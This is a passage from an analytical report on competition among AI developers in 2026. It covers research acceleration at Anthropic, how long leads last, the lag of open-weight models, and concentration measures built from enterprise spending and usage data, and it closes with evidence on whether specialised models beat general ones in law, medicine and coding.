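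Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling implies a much larger increase in research labour. Part of a model's improvement comes from growth in computing power, which didn't speed up, so better methods must have arrived two to three times as fast. By her square-root formula, that takes four to nine times as much labour. She rounds this up to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's result is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading American developer automates its own research.

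Davidson is less sure. He takes the doubling as evidence against the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks, which is that extra labour hardly helps. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He thinks the evidence "could still go either way".

The size of the doubling is also uncertain. METR's range is 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. The lower figure matters more for market structure, because Anthropic could double its own pace by catching up with methods that others already had. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running post begun in 2024), suspects that this happened. On Epoch AI's index of model capability, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through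 a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. Each lab led for a while after its speed-up. If Anthropic sped up by adopting the same innovation a year later, that is stronger evidence that methods spread between labs than that a leading lab pulls further ahead.

A lead in capability takes time to become a lead in sales. Amodei told Patel that individual programmers started using Claude Code many months before large companies, which need legal, security and compliance approval. A lead of two or three months could be over before a large company finishes those checks.

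### Changes of leadership and the open-weight lag

The leading AI developer has changed often. Axios reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI had looked unstoppable until the previous autumn, when Google took the lead. Anthropic had replaced Google by spring, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quickly ranked among the top models. By this account, the lead changed twice in roughly six months, although Axios mixes test results with sales and publicity.

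The leading developers' models performed similarly in March 2026, according to scores that Stanford HAI (2026) reports from the Arena, the successor to the LMSYS leaderboard. Anthropic led with 1,503 points. xAI and Google were less than ten points behind, OpenAI was 22 behind, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were 54 and 79 behind. At those scores, Anthropic's model had a 53 percent chance of beating OpenAI's in a direct comparison and a 61 percent chance of beating DeepSeek's. American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

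The scores were still close in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, and models from OpenAI and Google at 53. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the same company's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. Anthropic came first on all three dates, but rankings can change within weeks, so it may not have led throughout.

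Open-weight releases show more precisely how long a lead lasts. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the day a public proprietary model first reached the same Progress Index score and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
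| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

These lags show no clear trend since 2024. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, but only because no better open-weight model had appeared for 29 days. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months on its own index, and now estimates four months for the period since January 2026.

Other comparisons give longer lags. According to SemiAnalysis, the first open model to match GPT-4o came out in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or the questions may end up in the training data. Either would make a trailing model look closer to the leader than it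 is, so Raschka's lags of roughly two to six months may understate the gap on unfamiliar work.

### How methods reach rivals

Followers don't have to rediscover everything the leader knows, because some developers publish their methods. DeepSeek, for example, cut its training costs by using only 37 billion of its model's 671 billion parameters at a time and by doing the arithmetic at lower precision. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that these techniques appear in public technical reports and that several came from American research.

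Staff also take methods with them when they change employers. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI, and Microsoft gained a whole team's experience when it hired most of Inflection's employees. Departing researchers can't legally take a trained model, but they remember which experiments failed, so a new employer can avoid paying to repeat them.

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, using worked solutions from its own R1 model to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. A developer can also try it on a competitor's model, though terms of service usually forbid this. The new model learns only what the answers reveal. Outsiders can't distil a model they have no access to, so distillation can shorten a lead only after the leading model is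 released.

A leader may also have advantages that are harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could train directly on feedback from their users as those users work. A lab that only publishes weights gets little of that feedback, because other companies run its models.

Developers think their methods are worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic knew things its rivals hadn't yet discovered, and that it expected them to use the information quickly if they got it.

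### OpenAI's pre-training data

In March 2026, Grogan argued that pre-training gives no developer a lasting advantage. One of his examples was GPT-5, which OpenAI pre-trained with less computing power than GPT-4.5 but made more capable through later training. OpenAI has since published data that make pre-training look important again.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 as part of a proposal to limit capability growth. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words, notes the probability it gives to "chocolate",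 and takes the negative logarithm. The loss is the average of these values over many words or pieces of words. A loss of 0.7 means the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 50 percent.

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability of a correct prediction used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.12, more than the drop of about 0.07 over the previous three years.

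The old rate may help explain why so many developers caught up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of its progress came from later training, especially reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Rivals learned that kind of training fairly quickly. Catching up may become harder if progress now depends more on enormous pre-training runs and on secret ways of making them efficient.

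In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the faster fall, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the steep fall is a delayed gain that may not continue. The measurement may also be unreliable, since OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code and changed how it divides text into pieces partway through the series.

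The fall in loss had also not given OpenAI a runaway lead in public models by December. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released about nine months after OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, was only 64 days behind the proprietary frontier. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of capability show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

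Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with a curve of his own company's figures, which also falls over time. Readers can't compare the two curves directly to see who is ahead. As Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which lowers the loss on each piece. If two models both give a word a probability of one quarter, the model that treats the word as one piece has a loss of 1.39. The model that splits it into two pieces, each with a probability of one half, has a loss of 0.69 per piece, although its prediction is no better.

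### Leads that public rankings miss

Public rankings compare released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If a leader keeps each model private for four months and a follower releases its own immediately, a follower that appears three months behind is actually seven months behind. Because developers hold models back for different lengths of time, the order of the labs could also differ if private models were counted.

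OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress also includes several unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that two of these scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, a lead of about three weeks of progress. However, both may be variants of the public models, so the comparison doesn't show how far ahead an entirely new model would be.

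Unreleased models matter most if they speed up research, because rivals can't rent them. This would then be the situation in the table, where each lab works only with its own model and the gap in capability widens. Outsiders might see no sign of this for months.

The time between leader and follower wouldn't show this either, since it stays at six months in the example even as the leader becomes 43 times as capable. A better warning sign would be one developer improving faster than its rivals for longer than methods usually take to spread. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 doesn't qualify, because Anthropic had a similar one about a year later. If the next leader's speed-up went unmatched for two years, even by rivals with as much computing power, copying would no longer explain well why the field stays close. It would be more striking if that developer also kept its newest models private and its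 older ones still topped the public rankings.

Checking for this would require dated scores for unreleased models from several developers, measured on the same private tests. For pre-training, the developers could calculate loss per character of the same text, so that results would be comparable even if their models split text into pieces of different sizes. Even then, the measurements could show only that the usual ways of catching up had stopped working, not that a lead was permanent.

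## Spending and usage data on how concentrated the market is

The market looks more or less concentrated depending on whether one counts models, usage, customers or spending, because developers with similar capabilities can have very different sales. Open-weight models, for example, are only months behind the frontier but account for little enterprise spending.

### Enterprise spending

Many companies reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests, and they usually pay by the token. Menlo Ventures estimates that in September 2026 Anthropic received 55 percent of enterprise API spending, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. A year earlier, the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent. Squaring them gives the concentration index for each year:

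2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

These sums leave out the smaller developers, which had 12 percent of spending in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026. Including them would add at most 144 to the index for 2025 and 25 to the index for 2026, so the index rose from roughly 2,800 or 2,900 to about 4,070. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which fell from about 3.5 to 2.5.

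Menlo's core data come from a survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers, which the polling company Morning Consult ran from 8 to 26 September (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). The respondents controlled over $4 billion of AI spending (观察者网, 2026, *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI*). That is about 2 percent of the $177 billion Menlo estimates for all enterprise deployment, so the total must rest largely on extrapolation.

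Menlo also owns part of Anthropic. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, found in a competing survey that OpenAI received about 56 percent of spending on models. The Decoder reports that a16z polled 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, who expected OpenAI's share to be 53 percent in 2026 and Anthropic's and Google's to be 18 percent each. In each survey, the company that the investor had backed came first. However, a16z polled only very large companies, and did so before most of Anthropic's growth in 2026.

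Payment records support Menlo's ranking. Ramp provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, and Anthropic received 60.5 percent of its customers' spending on AI tokens in the week to 23 October, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Vercel, a web infrastructure company, runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) gives Anthropic 65 percent of the gateway's spending in July, and TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic's share had been above 60 percent every month since December 2025. However, Ramp and Vercel both serve many technology firms, which buy a lot of AI for programming, where Anthropic is strong.

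All of these shares also depend on how one defines the market. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four estimates of enterprise AI revenue published in 2025, which range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. A company with $10 billion in sales would have 27 percent of the market under the smallest estimate and less than 1 percent under the largest.

### Companies that pay several developers

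Ramp also counts how many businesses pay each developer anything at all. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8 percent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, the former xAI. Altogether, 56.8 percent paid for some kind of AI. We can't square these percentages to get a concentration index, because a business that pays two developers appears in both figures. But we can use them to estimate how many businesses pay both leaders:

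44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6

At least 28.6 percent of businesses, or half of those that pay for AI, pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. This minimum comes from a subtraction that assumes every business paying for AI pays at least one of the two. Some pay only other suppliers, so the true overlap is probably larger.

For January, the same subtraction gives an overlap of 8.6 percent, but Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports a measured overlap of 16 percent, up from 8 percent a year earlier. The difference implies that about 7.4 percent of businesses paid only for other AI products. If the same proportion did so in October, about 36 percent of businesses paid both leaders.

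Larger companies also use models from more than one developer. In a16z's survey, 78 percent of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44 percent used Anthropic's, so at least 22 percent used both. In a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies from the data firm Yipit, which a16z cites, about 85 percent used OpenAI and about 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least 40 percent used both.

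Anthropic won many of its customers without taking them from OpenAI. In January, 79 percent of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, and both developers lost about 4 percent of their customers a month. If businesses were replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, OpenAI would have been losing customers faster. Even so, if the monthly rate stayed constant, each developer would lose 39 percent of its current customers within a year.

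*OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) says that companies regularly change suppliers when new models come out. A business that already pays two developers can move its spending without cancelling either service, by sending more requests to one and fewer to the other. High-volume workloads on Vercel's gateway use more than 30 models on average.

Ramp's count gives every customer equal weight, so a business that pays Anthropic $10,000 a month and OpenAI $20 counts equally as a customer of both. The sample covers more than 85,000 US businesses but leans towards start-ups and technology companies, and Kitson notes that it leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems. The count also misses free products and accounts that employees pay for themselves.

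### Counting releases, tokens and dollars

Akimitsu's figures suggest a much less concentrated market than Menlo's. He calculated one of his indexes, about 490, from the number of frontier models each organisation released in 2025. The list has 164 models, so "frontier" here covers far more than the few leading developers.

An organisation that released ten of those models would have a 6 percent share and add only 37 to the index. Each model counts once, however many people use it. Akimitsu's figure is equivalent to about 20 equal-sized developers. This is useful evidence that many organisations can build advanced models, but it doesn't show how many can sell them.

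His second index uses tokens processed by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the customer chooses. On 20 July 2026, the largest developer had 19 percent of the tokens and no other reached 16 percent, which gives an index of 1,149. Akimitsu warns that this is a snapshot of a single platform.

It was also soon out of date. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models handled 80.4 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 38 percent, in the week to 22 November. Since 38 squared is more than 1,400, DeepSeek alone contributed more to the index in November than all developers together did in July. Yicai Global adds that OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and consumer apps.

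陈 (2026) reports in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that OpenRouter's customers spend more on implementing software than on any other task. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of that spending in November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent.

| What the index counts | Date | Index | Equivalent number of equal-sized developers |
|---|---|---|---|
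| Frontier model releases (Akimitsu) | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Enterprise API spending (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | about 4,070 | 2.5 |

Price explains most of the gap between open-weight models' share of tokens and their share of spending. 岳 gives their average price as $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. If a company uses 100 million tokens, 19 percent of them on open-weight models as in Menlo's data, the costs are:

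Open-weight models: 19 × $0.13 = $2.47

Closed models: 81 × $0.70 = $56.70

Open-weight models then account for 4.2 percent of the bill, close to Menlo's figure of 4 percent. Vercel found a similar gap on its gateway in June, when open-weight models handled 29 percent of tokens but accounted for under 4 percent of spending.

Lower prices can also reduce open-weight models' share of spending while their use grows quickly. According to 观察者网, US enterprises' use of open-weight models rose 22.5-fold in a year, compared with 12.1-fold for closed models. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent, but their average price fell by about two thirds and their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent.

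The open-weight part of the market is also concentrated. Moonshot's Kimi models take 61 percent of US enterprises' spending on open-weight models, DeepSeek 15 percent, Z.ai's GLM 11 percent, Meta's Llama 7 percent and Alibaba's Qwen 3 percent. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,125, slightly higher than for enterprise APIs as a whole. Moonshot has less market power than these figures suggest, because other companies can host Kimi and compete with Moonshot to sell access to it.

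Popularity among open-weight models changes quickly too. The investor Tunguz describes how MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek, the early leader on OpenRouter, before newer releases changed the order again. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent in one month, while its share of spending stayed near 1 percent.

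### Falling prices

Buyers now pay much less per token than they did in early 2026. Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 in September, a drop of 41 percent, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). In November, Kharazian reported a further 21 percent fall in one month. On OpenRouter, the average price fell 83 percent between early January and mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). But prices on Vercel's gateway rose almost 20 percent in May before falling 13.6 percent in July.

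An average price can fall even if no developer cuts its prices. If a company sends half its tokens to a model that costs $1 per million and half to one that costs 10 cents, it pays 55 cents per million on average. If it sends only a fifth to the expensive model, the average drops to 28 cents. Ramp found that OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices and that some businesses had also made cheaper models the default for their staff. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53 percent in August to 45 percent in September.

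Lower prices don't prove that competition is strong, because a monopolist whose costs fall will usually cut its price too. In the earlier Cournot example, when the cost of serving a customer falls by 1, a monopolist lowers its price by 0.50 and four competing firms lower theirs by 0.80. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what each model costs to run, which developers rarely publish.

Token prices are also a poor guide to value for money. In July, PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) listed output prices of $6 per million tokens for Grok 4.5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. If each attempt at a task uses a million output tokens, and the cheaper model needs five attempts while the more expensive one needs only one, the task costs $30 with the cheaper model and $25 with the other. This may be why Vercel's customers buy so much from Anthropic even though they pay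 4.4 times the average price of other developers' tokens.

Price cuts can also distort market shares. SaaStr reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. If all of Anthropic's API customers paid 40 percent less for the same work and nothing else changed, its share of spending in Menlo's data would fall from 55 to 42 percent.

### The customers who supply most of the revenue

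Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In October, the typical company in this group spent about $10,200 per employee on AI, about 625 times the $16.32 per employee that the median business on Ramp spent.

Ramp's data is too limited to support SaaStr's conclusion that a few hundred companies produce most of the leading developers' revenue. One percent of Ramp's customers is about 850 companies, and the data excludes consumers, foreign customers and large corporations that use Ramp's competitors. Fortune (2026) is more careful and applies the 80 percent figure only to enterprise revenue. Still, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a change in demand from its largest customers could hurt its business.

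When a few customers account for most spending, spending shares can change much faster than customer counts. Suppose 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of spending, and each of them spends the same amount and buys from only one developer. If a quarter of these heavy users switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, 20 percent of all spending would move, but the share of businesses paying each developer would change by only 0.25 percentage points.

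Heavy users can also bargain with developers in ways that small customers can't, so a high concentration index may overstate a developer's power over them. Kharazian describes these users as largely venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services whose spending tends to rise and fall together. A drop in start-up funding could therefore hurt both OpenAI and Anthropic while leaving their market shares almost unchanged.

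Estimates of these companies' spending are unstable. Ramp first estimated that the top 1 percent spent about $7,400 per employee in July, then raised the figure to $7,976 when more transactions came in. By November, SaaStr put the July figure at $9,873. Reported cutbacks by heavy users in August may therefore reflect late data as much as a change in demand.

### SpaceXAI's entry

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put xAI's share of businesses at 4 percent in July. The company, now listed as SpaceXAI, was still at about 4.1 percent in September but rose to 6.3 percent in October. Kharazian expects a three-way race that will put more pressure on prices. He points to SpaceXAI's coding product, its popular consumer agent Grokbot and its very large supply of computing power.

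Anthropic was in a similar position not long ago. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) puts Anthropic's share of businesses at 7 percent in March 2025 and 14.3 percent that October. A year later it was 44.8 percent. Multi-homing makes this kind of growth easier, because a newcomer can win customers without persuading them to leave another developer.

But one good month is weak evidence that SpaceXAI will follow the same path. To change the market much, it would have to win spending as well as customers. If it gained 10 percentage points of the API market in Menlo's data, taking five each from Anthropic and OpenAI, the index would fall from about 4,070 to about 3,360, still far above the US threshold.

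SpaceXAI's growth is also little evidence that start-ups can enter the market. The company has computing power that few others can afford, so its success would show that a very rich company can enter, a possibility Amodei allowed for in his forecast of three or four developers.

### Consumer assistants

Consumers have a different favourite, ChatGPT. Hale (2026), in *The end of the AI honeymoon?*, reported in June that its share of the market had fallen below 50 percent for the first time, although it still had more than a billion monthly users. Google's Gemini was gaining among consumers in the same year that Google's share of enterprise API spending in Menlo's data fell from 21 to 9 percent, so a developer can gain in one market while it loses in another.

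ChatGPT's share, just under 50 percent, adds almost 2,500 to the concentration index on its own, so the consumer market is highly concentrated even if every rival is tiny. If Gemini had nearly all the rest, the index would approach 5,000. These shares are harder to interpret than enterprise spending because many consumers pay nothing, and someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini may count twice.

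### How long Anthropic's share might last

The concentration index measures a market at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the leader is secure or about to lose its place. If Anthropic and OpenAI swapped market shares every year, the index would never change.

The enterprise market was highly concentrated in 2023 and still is, but its leader has changed. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put OpenAI's share at 50 percent at the end of 2023 and 25 percent by mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32 percent. OpenAI's 2023 share alone contributed 2,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration.

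Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that higher concentration can simply mean that efficient firms are winning customers. Anthropic's growth may be an example. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that many companies switched to Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, often from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot or the coding company Cursor. Anthropic then began charging by use and customers' costs surged, but Claude Code kept its lead.

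One explanation is that Claude Code remained the best product. Another is that companies had trained their staff on it and built their work around it, which would make them slow to leave even for something better. Both would produce the same market share until a rival offers a clearly better or cheaper model. Customers' response to that model would show how many had stayed because switching is difficult.

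Customers who can switch easily, such as those on OpenRouter, who can change models with very little work, have already begun to do so. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that in the week of 7 September, OpenRouter customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. Google passed Anthropic there on 30 November, though that lead covers a single day. Among Ramp's customers, many of whom have subscriptions and trained staff, Anthropic still had 60.5 percent of token spending in late October.

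Agents could make switching harder. A company that runs many of them needs an orchestration platform, software that controls when each agent acts, what it may access and what happens if a step fails. Marshall reports on an August survey in which VentureBeat asked companies with at least 100 employees which platform they mainly used. Of the 162 that named one, 33 percent chose OpenAI's, 24 percent Google's and 11 percent Anthropic's.

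OpenAI's first place in that survey is weak evidence. The respondents chose to take part, and many came from mid-sized companies outside technology. The leader had also been Microsoft in spring, Anthropic in June and Microsoft again in July. Companies are unlikely to have changed platforms that often, so the changing sample probably explains most of these shifts.

The survey is more useful on how companies plan to manage their agents. Twenty-six percent expected a model developer's own service to be their main control system by the end of 2026, while 33 percent expected to combine such a service with outside software. Their most common worry about giving a developer this control was that it would limit their choice of models and tools. A company that does so may keep paying two developers but find it expensive to move its agents between them. Ramp's overlap figure could therefore keep rising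 even as switching becomes harder.

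## Model comparisons on whether separate markets need separate labs

Anthropic leads in business spending and OpenAI leads among consumers, but both sell general models, so their different strengths don't show that the two markets need different kinds of lab. The markets would need different labs only if a lab that specialised in one field could build something a general lab couldn't match, or couldn't match cheaply enough to make it worthwhile.

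### Why competition might produce specialists

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company SSI, expects specialised companies to emerge. "Competition loves specialization," he told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He imagined one company becoming much better than its rivals in one complicated area of the economy, another in a different area, and a third in litigation. Each would have used so much computing power and gained so much experience in its own field that the others wouldn't want to repeat the effort.

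As in the earlier Cournot example, a second company will stay out of a field whose profits can cover only one company's training costs. This explains why each field might have only one supplier, but not why the supplier would differ from field to field. The company that trained an AI lawyer could train an AI accountant next. Patel raised a similar objection in the interview, saying that the first company to build an AI that learns as people do could assign copies to learn every job in the economy. Companies would end up in different fields only if several reached that point at about the same time.

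Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a "strong intuition" that things would go differently. He was describing a kind of AI he expected to take 5 to 20 years to build, so today's market isn't a direct test of his prediction.

In *Does one large model rule them all?* (2023), Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia ranked the jobs AI could do by value and made a prediction that is easier to check: specialised systems would take the most valuable jobs, such as coding and image creation, and general models would handle the many smaller ones, such as sorting one company's customer requests. They reasoned that buyers of valuable work will pay for even small improvements, and that fixing the last faults usually takes work specific to the job.

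They used self-driving cars as an example. If a future general model turned out to be good at driving, a carmaker would add it to its existing system, test the result and find faults. Engineers would then fix them with parts made for driving, and might eventually replace the general model altogether.

Raghu and her co-authors allowed for one exception to their forecast that general models would become cheap, interchangeable goods. If the models became ten times as expensive and proportionally more useful, a few of them would avoid that outcome. Training costs have since risen at least tenfold, and businesses spend most of their model budgets on the newest models, so the exception may describe the market better than the main forecast does.

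### Advantages that a specialist might keep

Private data is the most obvious advantage for specialised labs. Raghu and colleagues argue that a company with valuable records won't let outsiders train on them, so it will build its own system or work with a chosen partner. But a general model can search private records while answering a question, without training on them. The owner can charge for that access without ever training a model.

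Companies that sell specialised tools can also learn from how customers use them. A company that sells a legal tool can see which drafts lawyers accept and which sentences they rewrite, then adjust the model, the search software and the instructions that connect them. A developer that only supplies the model may see much less of this. That disadvantage disappears when the developer starts selling its own tool, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

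Specialised models can also be cheaper and faster. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares MedGemma, a family of small medical models from Google, with larger general ones. The larger models often scored better, but MedGemma beat some of them on medical images. The most compute-intensive model in the comparison needed 500 times as much computing power to run as the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. That difference matters to a hospital processing thousands of scans. However, Google adapted MedGemma from its general Gemma 3 models, so demand for a specialised model doesn't necessarily create room for a specialised lab.

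Regulation protects products more than it protects labs. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* describes Prof. Valmed, a medical AI system certified in Europe as a class IIb medical device. A general chatbot without that certification can't simply replace it, but a company can build a regulated product on another company's model. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that many hospitals are introducing assistants that run on general models and are advertised as compliant with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

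Buyers also want different behaviour from a model. A programmer may want a short answer and working code, while someone chatting with a fictional character may want a long conversation. Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that pre-trained models are much alike because developers train them on the same data, and that differences start to emerge in later training. If so, one developer can train several versions of the same model to behave differently.

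### Why general models often catch up

Work in one field often draws on skills from others. Answering a doctor's question may require statistics, careful reading and clear writing as well as medical knowledge. A developer that improves a general model's reasoning can use that improvement in every field.

General models soon outperformed early specialised ones for this reason. In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on a mixture of financial documents and general text. Within months, GPT-4 outscored it on several financial tests without special training in finance. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that general models often overtake smaller specialised ones once they are large enough to take in text, images and data from the field.

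Further training doesn't always restore the specialist's lead. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs? (2025)* compares general models with specialised medical models that interpret both images and text. After similar extra training for the task, the general models matched or beat the medical ones in the vast majority of settings.

Specialised models can still beat general ones on narrow tasks with a fixed set of permitted answers. Broad knowledge helps little on these tasks, because only one answer is right and a plausible but wrong one is useless. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies (2026)* tests whether models can match medical terms to entries in standard catalogues. General models were less accurate on average than models trained for the task, and often gave false matches.

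### Legal research

Products aimed at lawyers show how small a specialist's advantage can be. In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 research questions from US law firms to ChatGPT and to three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. ChatGPT and the legal tools both averaged 80 percent for accuracy, according to the company's *VLAIR* (2025).

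The legal tools scored 6 points higher on average for citing relevant and valid law. Citations made up 40 percent of the total score, so this lead added only about 2.4 points to the overall result. All four products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, compared with 69 percent for practising lawyers who worked without generative AI.

Access to legal databases probably explains the better citations, and Vals AI notes that many of the largest legal AI vendors have announced content partnerships. When a question involved the laws of more than one state or country, ChatGPT's score stayed the same, while most other participants' scores fell sharply.

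These results may not apply to the strongest legal products. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the market leaders did not take part. Vendors could withdraw before publication, which may have removed weak scores. Even so, a lawyer choosing between these four products would have had little reason to expect the specialised legal ones to be more accurate.

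### Coding

Cursor, which makes coding software, has better evidence that specialisation can work. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's general open-weight model, into a programming model. Cursor first continued pre-training on data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on many programming tasks in copies of the environment that its customers use.

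The table shows percentage scores from Cursor's report. Where the report gives more than one score, the table uses the one from Cursor's own test runs. For Claude on Terminal-Bench, Cursor used the public leaderboard's score with Claude Code.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
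| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 greatly improved on Kimi and came close to the best general models of March 2026. The biggest gain was on CursorBench, which Cursor wrote from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks resemble real work more closely than most public tests, because the requests are vague and the median task changes 181 lines of code. But Cursor trained Composer 2 to work in Cursor's own software, which gives the model an advantage on this test.

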